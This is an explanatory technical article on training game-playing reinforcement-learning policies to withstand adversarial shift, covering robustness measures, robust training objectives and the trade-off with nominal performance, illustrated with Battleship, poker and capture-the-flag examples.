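# Training game policies to withstand adversarial shift, and what it does to their ordinary performance

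## What is a robust game policy, and how is robustness measured?

A game policy is a rule that picks a move from what a player has observed so far. In most current game programs, the rule is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The program plays many games, receives numerical rewards for how they go, and adjusts the network to make rewarding moves more likely. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The expectation is taken over the games the program plays in training. A robust policy continues to perform well when someone changes the games to make it do worse, for instance by sending in an opponent who has studied its habits or by hiding pieces in the places it searches last.

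A robust policy does not necessarily play well. In *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains*, Ahuja (2026) trained Battleship policies and reduced the difference in shots needed between ordinary and shifted ship placement from 10.3 to 3.1. Yet simple programs that track possible ship locations needed about half as many shots as these policies in both conditions. Interpreting such a result requires a few definitions and attention to what each measure of robustness leaves out.

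Training games often come from self-play, in which a policy plays against copies or past versions of itself (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). Self-play supplies as many opponents as the developers' budget allows, all of roughly the right strength. But these opponents may play much alike, so a policy can become strong without ever meeting the style of play that would defeat it.

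Poker and Battleship are games of hidden, or imperfect, information because players cannot see the whole position, as they can in chess and Go. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) defines the usual terms. The history is the full record of what has happened, which no player sees directly. A player's information set contains every history consistent with that player's own moves and observations. A policy has to treat all the histories in an information set alike, because the player cannot tell them apart.

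When part of a game's state is hidden, a player can weigh the possible states by how likely they are. The belief state is the set of probabilities the player should give to those states, based on what it has observed. In Battleship, one player places ships on a grid and the other fires at cells, learning only whether each shot missed, hit or sank a ship. The belief state gives a probability to every legal layout, and the result of each shot rules some layouts out. A belief-based searcher estimates these probabilities during play and uses them to compute its move. A neural network can choose a move without estimating them explicitly. The networks Ahuja trained, for example, take a board of hits and misses as input and output a shot. A one-player problem with a hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

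The nominal distribution is the range of opponents or starting conditions that researchers choose to represent a policy's ordinary use. Ahuja's nominal condition is a generator named UNIFORM that places ships at random. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a bot picked at random from a population for each episode. Neither has to resemble how people play, and how meaningful a policy's "ordinary" performance is depends on the distribution used to measure it.

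An adversarial shift is a change in opponents or conditions chosen to make the policy perform badly. Testers often use a fixed shifted distribution, called a stress distribution, which may be much less damaging than the worst shift an adversary could find.

### Three kinds of adversarial shift

The most familiar kind of adversarial shift is a hostile opponent. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes experiments with simulated robots in which one robot tries to cross a finish line and the other wins by stopping it. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% of the time steps used to train the runner. The new blocker won 86% of episodes without ever standing up, while a normally trained blocker won 47%. It won by moving its body in ways the runner's policy could not handle, with no changes to the runner's sensors or the rules. An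 opponent trained to beat one fixed policy is called an adversarial policy, and it may play poorly against other opponents.

A second kind of shift acts only once, before the first move, through the hidden starting conditions. In Battleship, for example, an adversary picks a probability distribution over ship layouts, and a layout drawn at random from it determines the answer to every shot. Ahuja points to the same structure outside games, in a diagnosis system that faces an unknown fault or a robot with unknown physical parameters. In Battleship, the person hiding the ships is also an opponent, so a hostile start is a hostile opponent with a single move. Treating it separately is still useful because the adversary's options are then just a list of layouts and their probabilities.

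An adversary can make a policy fail without changing how often each hidden bit is 1. Ahuja gives a small example with two hidden bits, where the policy sees the first and always guesses that the second is the same. The policy is always right if the adversary makes the bits agree and always wrong if it makes them differ, yet in both cases each bit is 1 exactly half the time. Similarly, a heat map of how often ships occupy each cell in Battleship isn't enough to determine how hard a set of layouts is for a given policy, because the difficulty also depends on which cells are occupied together.

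The remaining kind leaves the opponent and the starting position unchanged but disturbs what the policy observes, which action takes effect, or how the game responds. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than sixty test tasks with such disturbances, which can be random noise or chosen by an adversary to do the most harm within a set limit. Schott and colleagues distinguish false observations, which do harm only if they change the policy's decision, from changes in the game's dynamics, which alter everything that follows whatever the policy decides.

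An adversary can also change the rules. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) let one remove legal moves before the player chose. In a simplified poker game with 5,531 information states for the player under attack, a trained policy scored −0.09 per hand with all moves available, −0.63 when moves were removed at random, and −3.00 when a trained adversary chose which ones to remove. Part of the gap between random and adversarial removal could come from a difference in how many states were affected. When Kujur held that number equal in a smaller version of the game, the trained adversary still did a little over twice as much damage as random removal.

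A claim that a policy is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of shift, because protection against one kind may not help with another. For example, a perfect poker strategy guarantees a result against any opponent who plays by the rules, but the guarantee no longer holds if the option to raise is removed. Kujur makes this point about equilibrium-finding algorithms, which assume that the tree of possible moves does not change.

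### The measures and what they miss

Let $z$ stand for a condition, such as a ship layout or an opponent, and let $\ell(\pi, z)$ be the average loss of policy $\pi$ in that condition. In Battleship the loss is the number of shots needed to sink every ship. In a game with points, it is the score with its sign reversed. Given a nominal distribution $\rho_{\text{nom}}$ and a stress distribution $\rho_{\text{stress}}$, the basic quantities are

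$$L_{\text{nom}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho_{\text{nom}}}[\ell(\pi, z)], \qquad L_{\text{stress}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho_{\text{stress}}}[\ell(\pi, z)],$$

$$\Delta(\pi) = L_{\text{stress}}(\pi) - L_{\text{nom}}(\pi).$$

The last of these is the robustness gap, the figure that fell from 10.3 to 3.1 in Ahuja's experiment. Nominal loss can look excellent even when the policy fails badly in conditions that are rare in ordinary play. Stress loss covers only the one shifted distribution that the tester thought of. The gap is limited to that same distribution and has two other problems. It doesn't show how well the policy plays overall, and it reflects the difficulty of the condition as well as the policy's weakness, because some layouts take more shots to clear even with ideal play.

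Worst-case loss replaces the single stress distribution by a stated set $Z$ of conditions:

$$W(\pi) = \max_{z \in Z} \ell(\pi, z).$$

Letting the adversary mix conditions does not change the worst-case figure, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) uses the same idea for a set of hidden environments and scores a policy by its value in the worst of them. The figure depends heavily on the choice of $Z$. If $Z$ omits the condition that an adversary will use, the figure is falsely reassuring. Schott and colleagues warn that if $Z$ is enormous, a policy that must do equally well everywhere ends up giving every action the same probability. A single extreme condition can also determine the figure, however unlikely that condition is.

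Exploitability compares the worst case with the best worst case that anybody could achieve. A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed policy. A minimax policy has the lowest possible worst-case loss, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, that lowest figure is the value of the game, $V^*$. When $Z$ covers everything the opponent may do,

$$V^* = \min_{\pi} W(\pi), \qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi) = W(\pi) - V^*.$$

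The minimum is taken over randomised policies too. When both players have a policy to assess, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) adds the two players' shortfalls, a total known as NashConv, and divides it by the number of players.

Measuring exploitability can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary matches. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train a policy for Leduc poker, a miniature poker game. The policy lost only 0.72 per game against a strategy from an algorithm that approaches optimal play. But its NashConv, a measure of exploitability, was 4.78, slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player choosing moves at random.

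But exploitability is a poor measure of general strength. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so both are maximally exploitable. A player with zero exploitability, meanwhile, may win less than it could against a fixed weak opponent. The shortfall can be as large as the difference between what a best response would earn and the value of the game (*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, 2026). The rock-paper-scissors benchmark reports average return against its bots separately from exploitability for this sort of reason.

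Exploitability is also hard to compute, because finding an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues call such a pass barely feasible for two-player limit hold'em poker, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and hopeless for the no-limit game, which has about $10^{160}$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues have since released exact calculations for five large games in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), and used them across more than 7,000 training runs. In still larger games, researchers train an opponent to exploit the policy and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) notes of its own tests on a Liar's Poker program, because a better exploiter might win more.

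These lower bounds on exploitability can fall well below the true value. Timbers and colleagues tested their neural-network exploiter in cases where they knew the correct answer. It recovered 86% of the available gain against random play in Leduc poker, and 69% against a hold'em player who always calls. The rock-paper-scissors benchmark avoids training an exploiter by using the most damaging of its existing bots, which on average gains about 75% as much as a specially trained exploiter. A low measured figure may therefore mean that the policy is sound or only that the attack was weak. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that in a game with several players, a group can look hard to exploit by following prearranged moves and uniting against anyone who deviates, even if none of them plays well.

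All of these are averages within each condition. To look at the bad games themselves, let $X$ be the loss in a single game and $F^{-1}(u)$ the loss at the $u$-th fraction of games, ranked from best to worst. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at the 10% level is

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.10}(X) = \frac{1}{0.10}\int_{0.90}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

which is the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes. Ahuja reports it beside the 95th percentile, the number of shots that 95% of games do not exceed. The percentile takes no account of how bad the games beyond it are, and CVaR does.

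*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) gives a second interpretation of the formula that connects it to adversarial shift. CVaR equals the worst average loss that an adversary could cause if it could multiply the probability of any outcome by at most ten. Multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero, which is why CVaR ignores layouts that never occur in the nominal distribution. CVaR also doesn't separate the effects of bad conditions from those of bad luck. In a bounded game, it can reach a maximum. No Battleship game on a board of 100 cells needs more than 100 shots, so the tail measures for weak policies cluster at that limit and no longer distinguish one policy from another.

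### A ship on five cells

A game small enough to work out by hand shows how much these measures can differ. A ship of length 2 lies on a strip of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It can occupy cells 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 or 4–5, and the four positions are equally likely under the nominal distribution.

A belief-based searcher might fire at cell 2 first. If it hits, the ship must be at 1–2 or 2–3. The searcher then tries cell 1, finishing in 2 shots if the ship is there and otherwise hitting cell 3 to finish in 3. If the first shot misses, the ship must be at 3–4 or 4–5. Both include cell 4, so the searcher fires there and is sure to hit. It then tries cell 3, finishing in 3 shots if the ship is there and otherwise hitting cell 5 to finish in 4. The four layouts take 2, 3, 3 and 4 shots, an average of 3.

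A player who fires at random, never at the same cell twice, finishes the game by hitting the second of the two ship cells. This happens on shot 2, 3, 4 or 5 with probability 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 respectively, so the game takes 4 shots on average. The average is the same for every layout because the random shots don't depend on where the ship is.

Another player tosses a coin before the game to choose between the searcher's plan and its mirror image, which opens at cell 4. It takes 2 or 4 shots on layout 1–2 and 3 either way on layout 2–3, and the other two layouts mirror these, so it averages 3 shots on every layout. No player can average fewer than 3 shots when the four layouts are equally likely, because the best plan that opens at cell 2, 3 or 4 uses 12 shots in total over the four layouts, and the best plan that opens at an end cell uses 13. The value of the game is therefore 3, and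 the coin-tossing searcher is a minimax policy.

| | Searcher | Random fire | Coin-tossing searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shots on 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Nominal loss | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Worst-case loss | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Gap between average and worst layout | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploitability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nominal CVaR, worst tenth | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The plain searcher does at least as well as random fire on every layout and better on three of the four, yet the gap ranks random fire above it and level with perfect play. The searcher has a gap only because it does well on the easy layouts. Worst-case loss and exploitability also fail to separate the searcher from random fire, and nominal loss and CVaR do not show the advantage of tossing the coin. Nominal and worst-case loss together rank all three policies correctly.

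The same problem arises in research on how policies transfer to new levels of a video game. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the generalisation gap as the average return on training levels minus that on test levels, and notes that a random policy will probably have a gap of zero. It recommends judging policies by overall performance and using the gap as a supplementary measure. It adds that someone about to use an algorithm in an unfamiliar setting may prefer a smaller gap to a higher test score, because performance is then less likely to fall far below what training suggested.

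Research on image classification has refined the use of a gap to measure robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) considers two models, one of which is more accurate on shifted images but also drops further from its ordinary accuracy. The paper proposes fitting a curve that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy across many standard models, and counting only a model's accuracy above that curve as "effective robustness". This partly corrects the gap's unfairness to strong models, but it requires many comparable models, which a single game experiment seldom has.

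An easier remedy is to report the score of random play as well. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play on ProcGen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels. In the game heist, policies that always took their most probable action had a gap of only 0.71 points between training and unseen levels, but they scored below random play on both. They completed about 5% of the unseen levels, against about 32% for random play. Keshari adds that a random baseline marks only the bottom of the scale and that a strong reference player should mark the top. A report on a game policy should therefore give its nominal and stress losses as absolute figures, alongside the losses of a random player and the best available program under the same two conditions.

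## What do robust training methods optimise?

A developer who wants a robust policy can change the games it trains on or what counts as a loss. Most robust training methods optimise one of four objectives, which are easiest to understand when compared with the ordinary objective. As before, $\ell(\pi, z)$ is the average loss of policy $\pi$ in condition $z$.

### Five objectives

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the nominal distribution:

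$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho_{\text{nom}}}[\ell(\pi, z)].$$

A condition that makes up 1% of ordinary play contributes only 1% of this average.

A weighted mixture adds a penalty for the worst failure:

$$\min_{\pi} \; (1-\varepsilon)\, L_{\text{nom}}(\pi) + \varepsilon \max_{z \in Z} \ell(\pi, z).$$

The developer sets $\varepsilon$, the share of games that the adversary controls. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, model a hijacker with only partial control of the opponent by choosing randomly between the opponent's usual policy and the adversary's at every move, rather than once per game. They prove that the damage cannot exceed $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step into the future and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The bound is loose in long games. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and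 $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is 200, although no policy can earn more than 100 in total.

Setting $\varepsilon$ to 1 gives the pure worst-case objective:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{z \in Z} \ell(\pi, z).$$

Here the nominal distribution drops out altogether.

Distributionally robust training keeps the nominal distribution but lets the adversary distort it up to a limit $\kappa$:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\rho \,:\, D(\rho \| \rho_{\text{nom}}) \le \kappa} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho}[\ell(\pi, z)].$$

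A common choice for the distance $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\rho(z)/\rho_{\text{nom}}(z))$ under the distorted distribution. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, apply this to robots whose physics may differ from the simulator's. Searching through every distribution within the limit is hopeless, but a standard result reduces the search to a single number $\eta$. In terms of losses, the inner maximum equals

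$$\min_{\eta > 0} \left\{ \frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \rho_{\text{nom}}}\!\left[e^{\eta \ell(\pi, z)}\right] + \frac{\kappa}{\eta} \right\},$$

and the adversary's best distribution multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{\eta \ell(\pi, z)}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Take the searcher on the five-cell strip, which needs 2, 3, 3 and 4 shots on four equally likely layouts. With a limit of 0.113, the adversary shifts the probabilities to 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, and the average rises from 3 to 3.33 shots. To put everything on the hardest layout, it would need a limit of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Conditional value at risk belongs to the same family, with a cap on how far each probability can grow in place of the KL limit.

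Minimax regret compares the policy with the best that any policy could do in each condition:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{z \in Z} \left[ \ell(\pi, z) - \min_{\pi'} \ell(\pi', z) \right].$$

Because regret counts only avoidable loss, a condition in which every player does badly no longer dominates the objective. Aggarwal and How (2026) show in *Beyond Bayesian Nash* that, against a fixed opponent, a policy with worst-case regret $R$ does at most $R$ worse on average than a player who knew the condition, whatever distribution the conditions come from. Minimising regret and minimising worst-case loss lead to different policies only if some conditions are harder than others even for a player who knows them. In Battleship, a player who knew the layout would need one shot per ship cell. If every layout contains the same fleet, that number is constant and the two objectives coincide.

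### One small game under all five

Aggarwal and How illustrate the differences with a game in which the policy picks one of five actions without knowing which of three conditions holds. The entries are payoffs, so higher is better.

| Condition (nominal probability) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (25%) | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 (70%) | 0.3 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
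| 3 (5%) | −0.6 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Actions A, B and C each suit one condition, while D and E are compromises. Aggarwal and How give the best choice for four of the objectives. The choice for the weighted mixture and all the resulting payoffs can be worked out from the same table.

| Objective | Best choice | Nominal payoff | Worst-case payoff | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal average | B | 0.81 | −0.80 | 2.30 |
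| Mixture, 10% adversarial | 93% D, 7% B | 0.69 | 0.41 | 1.09 |
| Distributionally robust | 89% D, 11% E | 0.69 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Worst case | 66% D, 18% A, 16% C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| Minimax regret | 39% A, 39% C, 22% D | 0.13 | −0.02 | 1.04 |

The distributionally robust choice assumes an adversary that can move up to a quarter of the probability from some conditions to others. Moving from this choice to the pure worst case lowers nominal payoff by 0.24 and raises worst-case payoff by only 0.02. Minimax regret does even worse in ordinary play. Action C yields 1.5 in the rare condition, so a policy that seldom picks C has a large regret there, and the objective ignores the condition's 5% probability.

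As a remedy, Aggarwal and How propose probabilistically robust minimax regret, or capped minimax regret. It fixes a threshold $\delta$ and assumes that any group of conditions with a total nominal probability of at most $\delta$ will stay at or below $\delta$ after the shift. The adversary may redistribute the remaining probability freely. With $\delta = 0.15$, condition 3 can never exceed 15%, but conditions 1 and 2 can swap probabilities completely. The best choice becomes 46% A and 54% E, with a nominal payoff of 0.65. The drawback is a payoff of −0.33 if condition 3 becomes certain, which the method assumes will not happen.

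### The training loop

In a large game, developers usually train an adversary to look for the worst condition. The basic procedure is a loop:

1. Train a policy on the nominal distribution and freeze it.
2. Train an adversary against the frozen policy, with the policy's loss as the adversary's reward. Since the policy no longer changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning.
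3. Add games against the adversary to the training data, in a chosen proportion.
4. Retrain the policy on the combined data.
5. Freeze the new policy, train the adversary again, and repeat until fresh adversaries gain little or the computing budget runs out.

Worst-case and minimax-regret training differ only in the adversary's step. Aggarwal and How show that once the adversary has fixed the probabilities of the conditions, minimising regret and maximising payoff give the same policy, because the benchmark against which regret is measured does not depend on the policy being trained. Retraining is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning under either objective.

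Stopping after one round is risky. Liu and colleagues point to the earlier experiments with robot blockers, in which retraining against one adversary helped against that adversary but could weaken the policy against others. More rounds do not necessarily help either, because the two sides may cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy always plays rock. The adversary learns paper, the retrained policy switches to scissors, the next adversary learns rock, and so on. Each round fixes the latest weakness, but the policy never gets closer to playing each move a third of the time, which is the only unexploitable strategy.

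Liu and colleagues address the cycling by making the adversary learn faster than the policy. The adversary stays close to a best response to the current policy, so the policy in effect descends on its worst-case loss instead of reacting to one opponent. They prove that their version converges to the most robust policy, and report more stable training in a miniature poker game and simulated sumo wrestling.

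The other common objective is performance against a population of opponents. The double-oracle method keeps a list of policies for each side and plays every pair against each other to fill a table of results. It then solves the table as a small game, which gives each side a mixture of its listed policies. Each side trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its own list, and the process repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, once all three moves are on both lists, the solution is to play each move a third of the time, and neither side can gain by switching to another strategy. When reinforcement learning supplies the best responses, the method is called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

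In a finite game with exact best responses, the double-oracle method stops at an equilibrium. Trained networks only approximate best responses, so a PSRO run can stop before it reaches one. Aggarwal and How's program also approximates regret, measuring it against the best policy found so far, because finding the best possible policy for every condition would take too much training. Regret therefore looks small in any condition where the program hasn't found a good policy.

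### Setting the adversary's strength and share

A developer running this loop has to choose how much harm the adversary may do and what share of the training data it supplies. In the small game above, if the adversary controls 5% of the games, the best choice is still B, as in ordinary training. At 10%, the best choice is to play D 93% of the time, which lowers the nominal payoff from 0.81 to 0.69 and raises the worst-case payoff from −0.80 to 0.41. The change happens almost all at once, at a share of about 9%, so a developer who tried only 5% might conclude that adversarial training has no effect.

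Depending on the objective, the adversary's strength may be the range of conditions in $Z$, the limit $\kappa$ on the distance from the nominal distribution, or the largest change the adversary can make to an observation. Kim and Sreenath describe $\eta$ as the control for trading performance against robustness. As $\eta$ grows, the adversary concentrates on the worst outcomes and moves further from the nominal model. They also warn against training on the worst of $m$ simulated outcomes. If the outcomes are equally likely, this amounts to a KL limit of $\log m$, so drawing more samples makes the adversary stronger.

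An adversary that is too strong can prevent a policy from learning. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, the policy can recover even if an attacker blanks out nearly everything it observes, but on the bridge the same attack makes it fall, whatever it has learned. Such attacks are useful when there is a slightly longer way round, because they teach the policy to take it. But if the bridge is the only route, the policy stops reaching the goal and no longer receives the reward it needs to improve.

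The policy may then learn that it is safest not to pursue the goal. Schott and colleagues show this in a grid world with one rewarding goal and several cells that end the game with a penalty. They used a standard method, without a neural network, to compute the policy with the best worst-case result against an adversary with wide power to change the movement rules. That policy avoided the path to the goal. More training would not have helped, because the policy was already optimal for the objective.

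Reward-preserving attacks limit the adversary by what they leave achievable. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward available after action $a$ in state $s$ to a policy that has adapted as well as possible to its circumstances. Write $Q_{\text{nom}}$ for its value without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ under the worst attack in the allowed set, and $Q_{\xi}$ under a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is permissible if

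$$Q_{\xi}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha \left( Q_{\text{nom}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) \right).$$

Suppose a policy could earn 10 from some position without an attack and 2 under the worst attack. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the attacker must leave the policy able to earn at least 6.8. Even a small disturbance may break this rule on the bridge, while a large one may satisfy it in open ground, so the strength of the attack varies with position.

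The setting $\alpha$ also determines how cautious the policy becomes. Roughly, a safer action is preferable when its advantage under the worst attack exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the reward it gives up in ordinary conditions. This multiple is 1.5 at $\alpha = 0.6$ and about 0.43 at $\alpha = 0.3$. In the grid world, a policy computed with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached the goal. If the allowed set is so large that the worst attack removes all reward everywhere, all actions are equally bad in the worst case, so a detour has no advantage there. The policy then learns to recover from disturbances but not to avoid danger.

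For neural networks, the best adapted policies are unknown, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the current policy instead. A second network estimates how much reward this copy would earn under attacks of different sizes. At each step the program tries 40 candidate sizes and finds the largest that meets the target. It then draws a size at random, mostly at or below that limit but occasionally above it, so that the estimates stay accurate for large attacks too. An established attack method picks the direction of the disturbance. The protection depends on how accurate the estimates are. The neural-network experiments, on a simulated running robot, cover false observations but not changed physics. In these experiments the method did better than training with attacks of a fixed size.

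### Capture the flag with a hidden flag

Aggarwal and How compared several of these objectives in a game of capture the flag on a map of 103 connected points. A Blue team has 16 steps to capture a flag, which is on the left, on the right or in the middle with nominal probabilities of 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55 respectively. The Red defenders know where the flag is, but Blue finds out only by getting close. Blue scores +1 for a capture and −1 otherwise.

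Blue was trained in four ways. The ordinary version used the nominal flag probabilities throughout. In the plain minimax-regret version, an adversary could choose any probabilities. The capped minimax-regret version limited the left flag's probability to at most 15% ($\delta = 0.15$). A distributionally robust version had the same cap, but its adversary minimised Blue's payoff instead of maximising its regret. In the three robust versions, the program recalculated the adversary's probabilities 14 times during training.

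Each version faced three Red opponents, each a fixed mixture of scripted defences that depended on the flag's true position. Aggarwal and How obtained these mixtures by solving a small starting game for Red under ordinary, minimax-regret and capped minimax-regret play. They ran 24 sets of twelve training runs, with one run per set for each pairing of a Blue method with a Red opponent. All the runs in a set began from the same network and random seed.

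In one set, against the ordinary Red opponent, worst-case regret was 0.332 for capped minimax regret, 0.467 for distributionally robust training and 1.154 for plain minimax regret. Ordinary training comes to about 0.78, based on its reported difference of 0.45 from capped minimax regret. These figures cover flag distributions within the 15% cap and measure each Blue team against the best policy that any of the four methods found for each flag. Since scores run from −1 to +1, a regret of 0.332 means about 17 percentage points fewer captures than that benchmark, and 1.154 means about 58 points fewer. Plain minimax regret did badly because its adversary chose the left flag for most of the run, which left Blue poorly prepared for the two likely flags.

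These are the average differences in worst-case regret across all 24 sets. A negative number means capped minimax regret had lower worst-case regret, and an asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

| Red opponent | Capped minus ordinary | Capped minus plain minimax regret | Capped minus distributionally robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.183* | −0.628* | +0.013 |
| Minimax regret | −0.146* | −0.039 | +0.033 |
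| Capped minimax regret | −0.155* | −0.059* | +0.005 |

Capped training had lower average regret than ordinary training against every opponent, but the advantage was not consistent across runs. It had lower regret in 17, 14 and 13 of the 24 sets respectively, so much of the average gain comes from runs in which ordinary training did very badly. Average payoff differed by less than 0.01 either way, with intervals of roughly ±0.08. That average covers all the flag distributions within the cap, so it does not measure the loss in payoff at the nominal distribution. The large advantage over plain minimax regret appeared against only one opponent. All the runs started from an imitation of the same scripted Blue policy, which Aggarwal and How note may have affected the comparison.

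Capped minimax regret and distributionally robust training showed no clear difference on this map. In the set of training records that Aggarwal and How examined closely, both adversaries had concentrated on the right flag, which may explain this. They therefore built a second map, with the middle flag harder to reach and the right flag easier. There, the payoff-minimising adversary put 85% on the middle flag, where Blue would do badly whatever it tried, while the regret-maximising adversary put 85% on the right flag, where Blue had the most to lose by playing badly. Against the ordinary Red opponent, capped minimax regret had the lower worst-case regret by 0.065 and the higher average payoff by 0.026. Distributionally robust training had the better worst-case payoff, by 0.044.

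## Must robustness cost nominal performance?

In the five-action game above, each step from ordinary training towards training purely for the worst case raised the guaranteed payoff and lowered the nominal one. In some games no policy can avoid this trade-off, while in others a single policy does best on both measures. A policy that is only partly trained may also be able to improve on both at once, so a fall in nominal performance after robust training doesn't prove that robustness caused it.

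### A game with a real trade-off

Two players each choose heads or tails in secret. Player 1 receives one unit if both choose heads, two units if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) use this version of matching pennies to show how much good play depends on beliefs about the opponent. Player 1 should always play heads if the opponent plays heads more than two thirds of the time, and always play tails if the opponent plays heads less often than that. At exactly two thirds, either choice earns player 1 an average of 2/3 of a unit.

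Let $h$ be the probability that player 1 plays heads. Player 1 earns $h$ against an opponent who always plays heads and $2(1-h)$ against one who always plays tails, so the guaranteed payoff is the smaller of the two:

$$G(h) = \min\{h,\; 2(1-h)\}.$$

This is largest at $h = 2/3$, where both terms equal 2/3. Playing heads two thirds of the time is therefore the minimax policy, and it earns 2/3 against any opponent.

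Now suppose the usual opponent plays heads 90% of the time. The nominal payoff is

$$N(h) = 0.9h + 0.1 \times 2(1-h) = 0.2 + 0.7h.$$

Always playing heads earns 0.9, but an opponent who switches to tails can hold that policy to 0. Between the minimax policy and always heads, raising $h$ by 0.1 adds 0.07 to the nominal payoff and takes 0.2 off the guarantee. Each unit of guaranteed payoff given up therefore buys 0.35 units of nominal payoff, and the performance frontier is the line

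$$N = 0.9 - 0.35\,G, \qquad 0 \le G \le \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

| Probability of heads | Nominal payoff | Guaranteed payoff | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | No |
| 0.667 (minimax) | 0.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | Yes |

How much ordinary payoff a player loses by being robust depends on the usual opponent. If that opponent plays heads with a probability $q$ above 2/3, the same calculation gives a loss of $(3q-2)/2$ for each unit of worst-case payoff gained. This ratio is 0.5 when the opponent always plays heads, 0.05 at 70% heads, and zero at two thirds. It is small when the usual opponent is close to the hardest one, who plays heads two thirds of the time. The opponent's predictability alone doesn't determine the loss. Always playing tails earns 1 against an opponent who tosses a fair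 coin, the least predictable kind, and moving to the minimax policy loses a third of a unit. The total loss is the same against an opponent who always plays heads.

### How the price changes along the frontier

Searching for a hidden target, as in Battleship, can involve a similar trade-off. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) studies a searcher who opens boxes one at a time and has a hint, possibly wrong, about which boxes to try. With ten boxes that each take one unit of time to open and a hint that names two of them, a searcher who opens the hinted boxes first needs 1.5 units on average if the hint is right and 6.5 if it is wrong. A searcher who tosses a coin to decide whether to open the hinted or the unhinted boxes first, and then opens each group in random order, needs 5.5 units on average wherever the target is, which is the best possible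 guarantee.

The frontier for this example is the line $2c + 8r = 55$, where $c$ is the average time when the hint is right and $r$ is the worst-case average. Trusting the hint fully raises $r$ by one and lowers $c$ by four, because the hint rules out eight of the ten boxes.

The trade-off is no longer constant if the searcher can overlook the target. Suppose there are two boxes, the searcher has a hint pointing to one, and a look in the right box finds the target only half the time. The safest plan averages 3.5 looks wherever the target is. Cutting the average to 3 when the hint is right raises the worst-case average from 3.5 to 4. Cutting it to 2.5 raises the worst case to 5, and cutting it to 2.25 raises it to 6. A searcher who looks only in the hinted box averages 2 looks if the hint is right, but never finds the target if it is wrong.

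In any two-player zero-sum game, each further unit of robustness along the frontier requires giving up at least as much nominal performance as the one before. Angelopoulos and colleagues in effect prove this by noting that a player can toss a coin before the game to choose between two policies. This combination does at least as well as the average of the two policies on both robustness and nominal performance, so the frontier cannot bend inwards.

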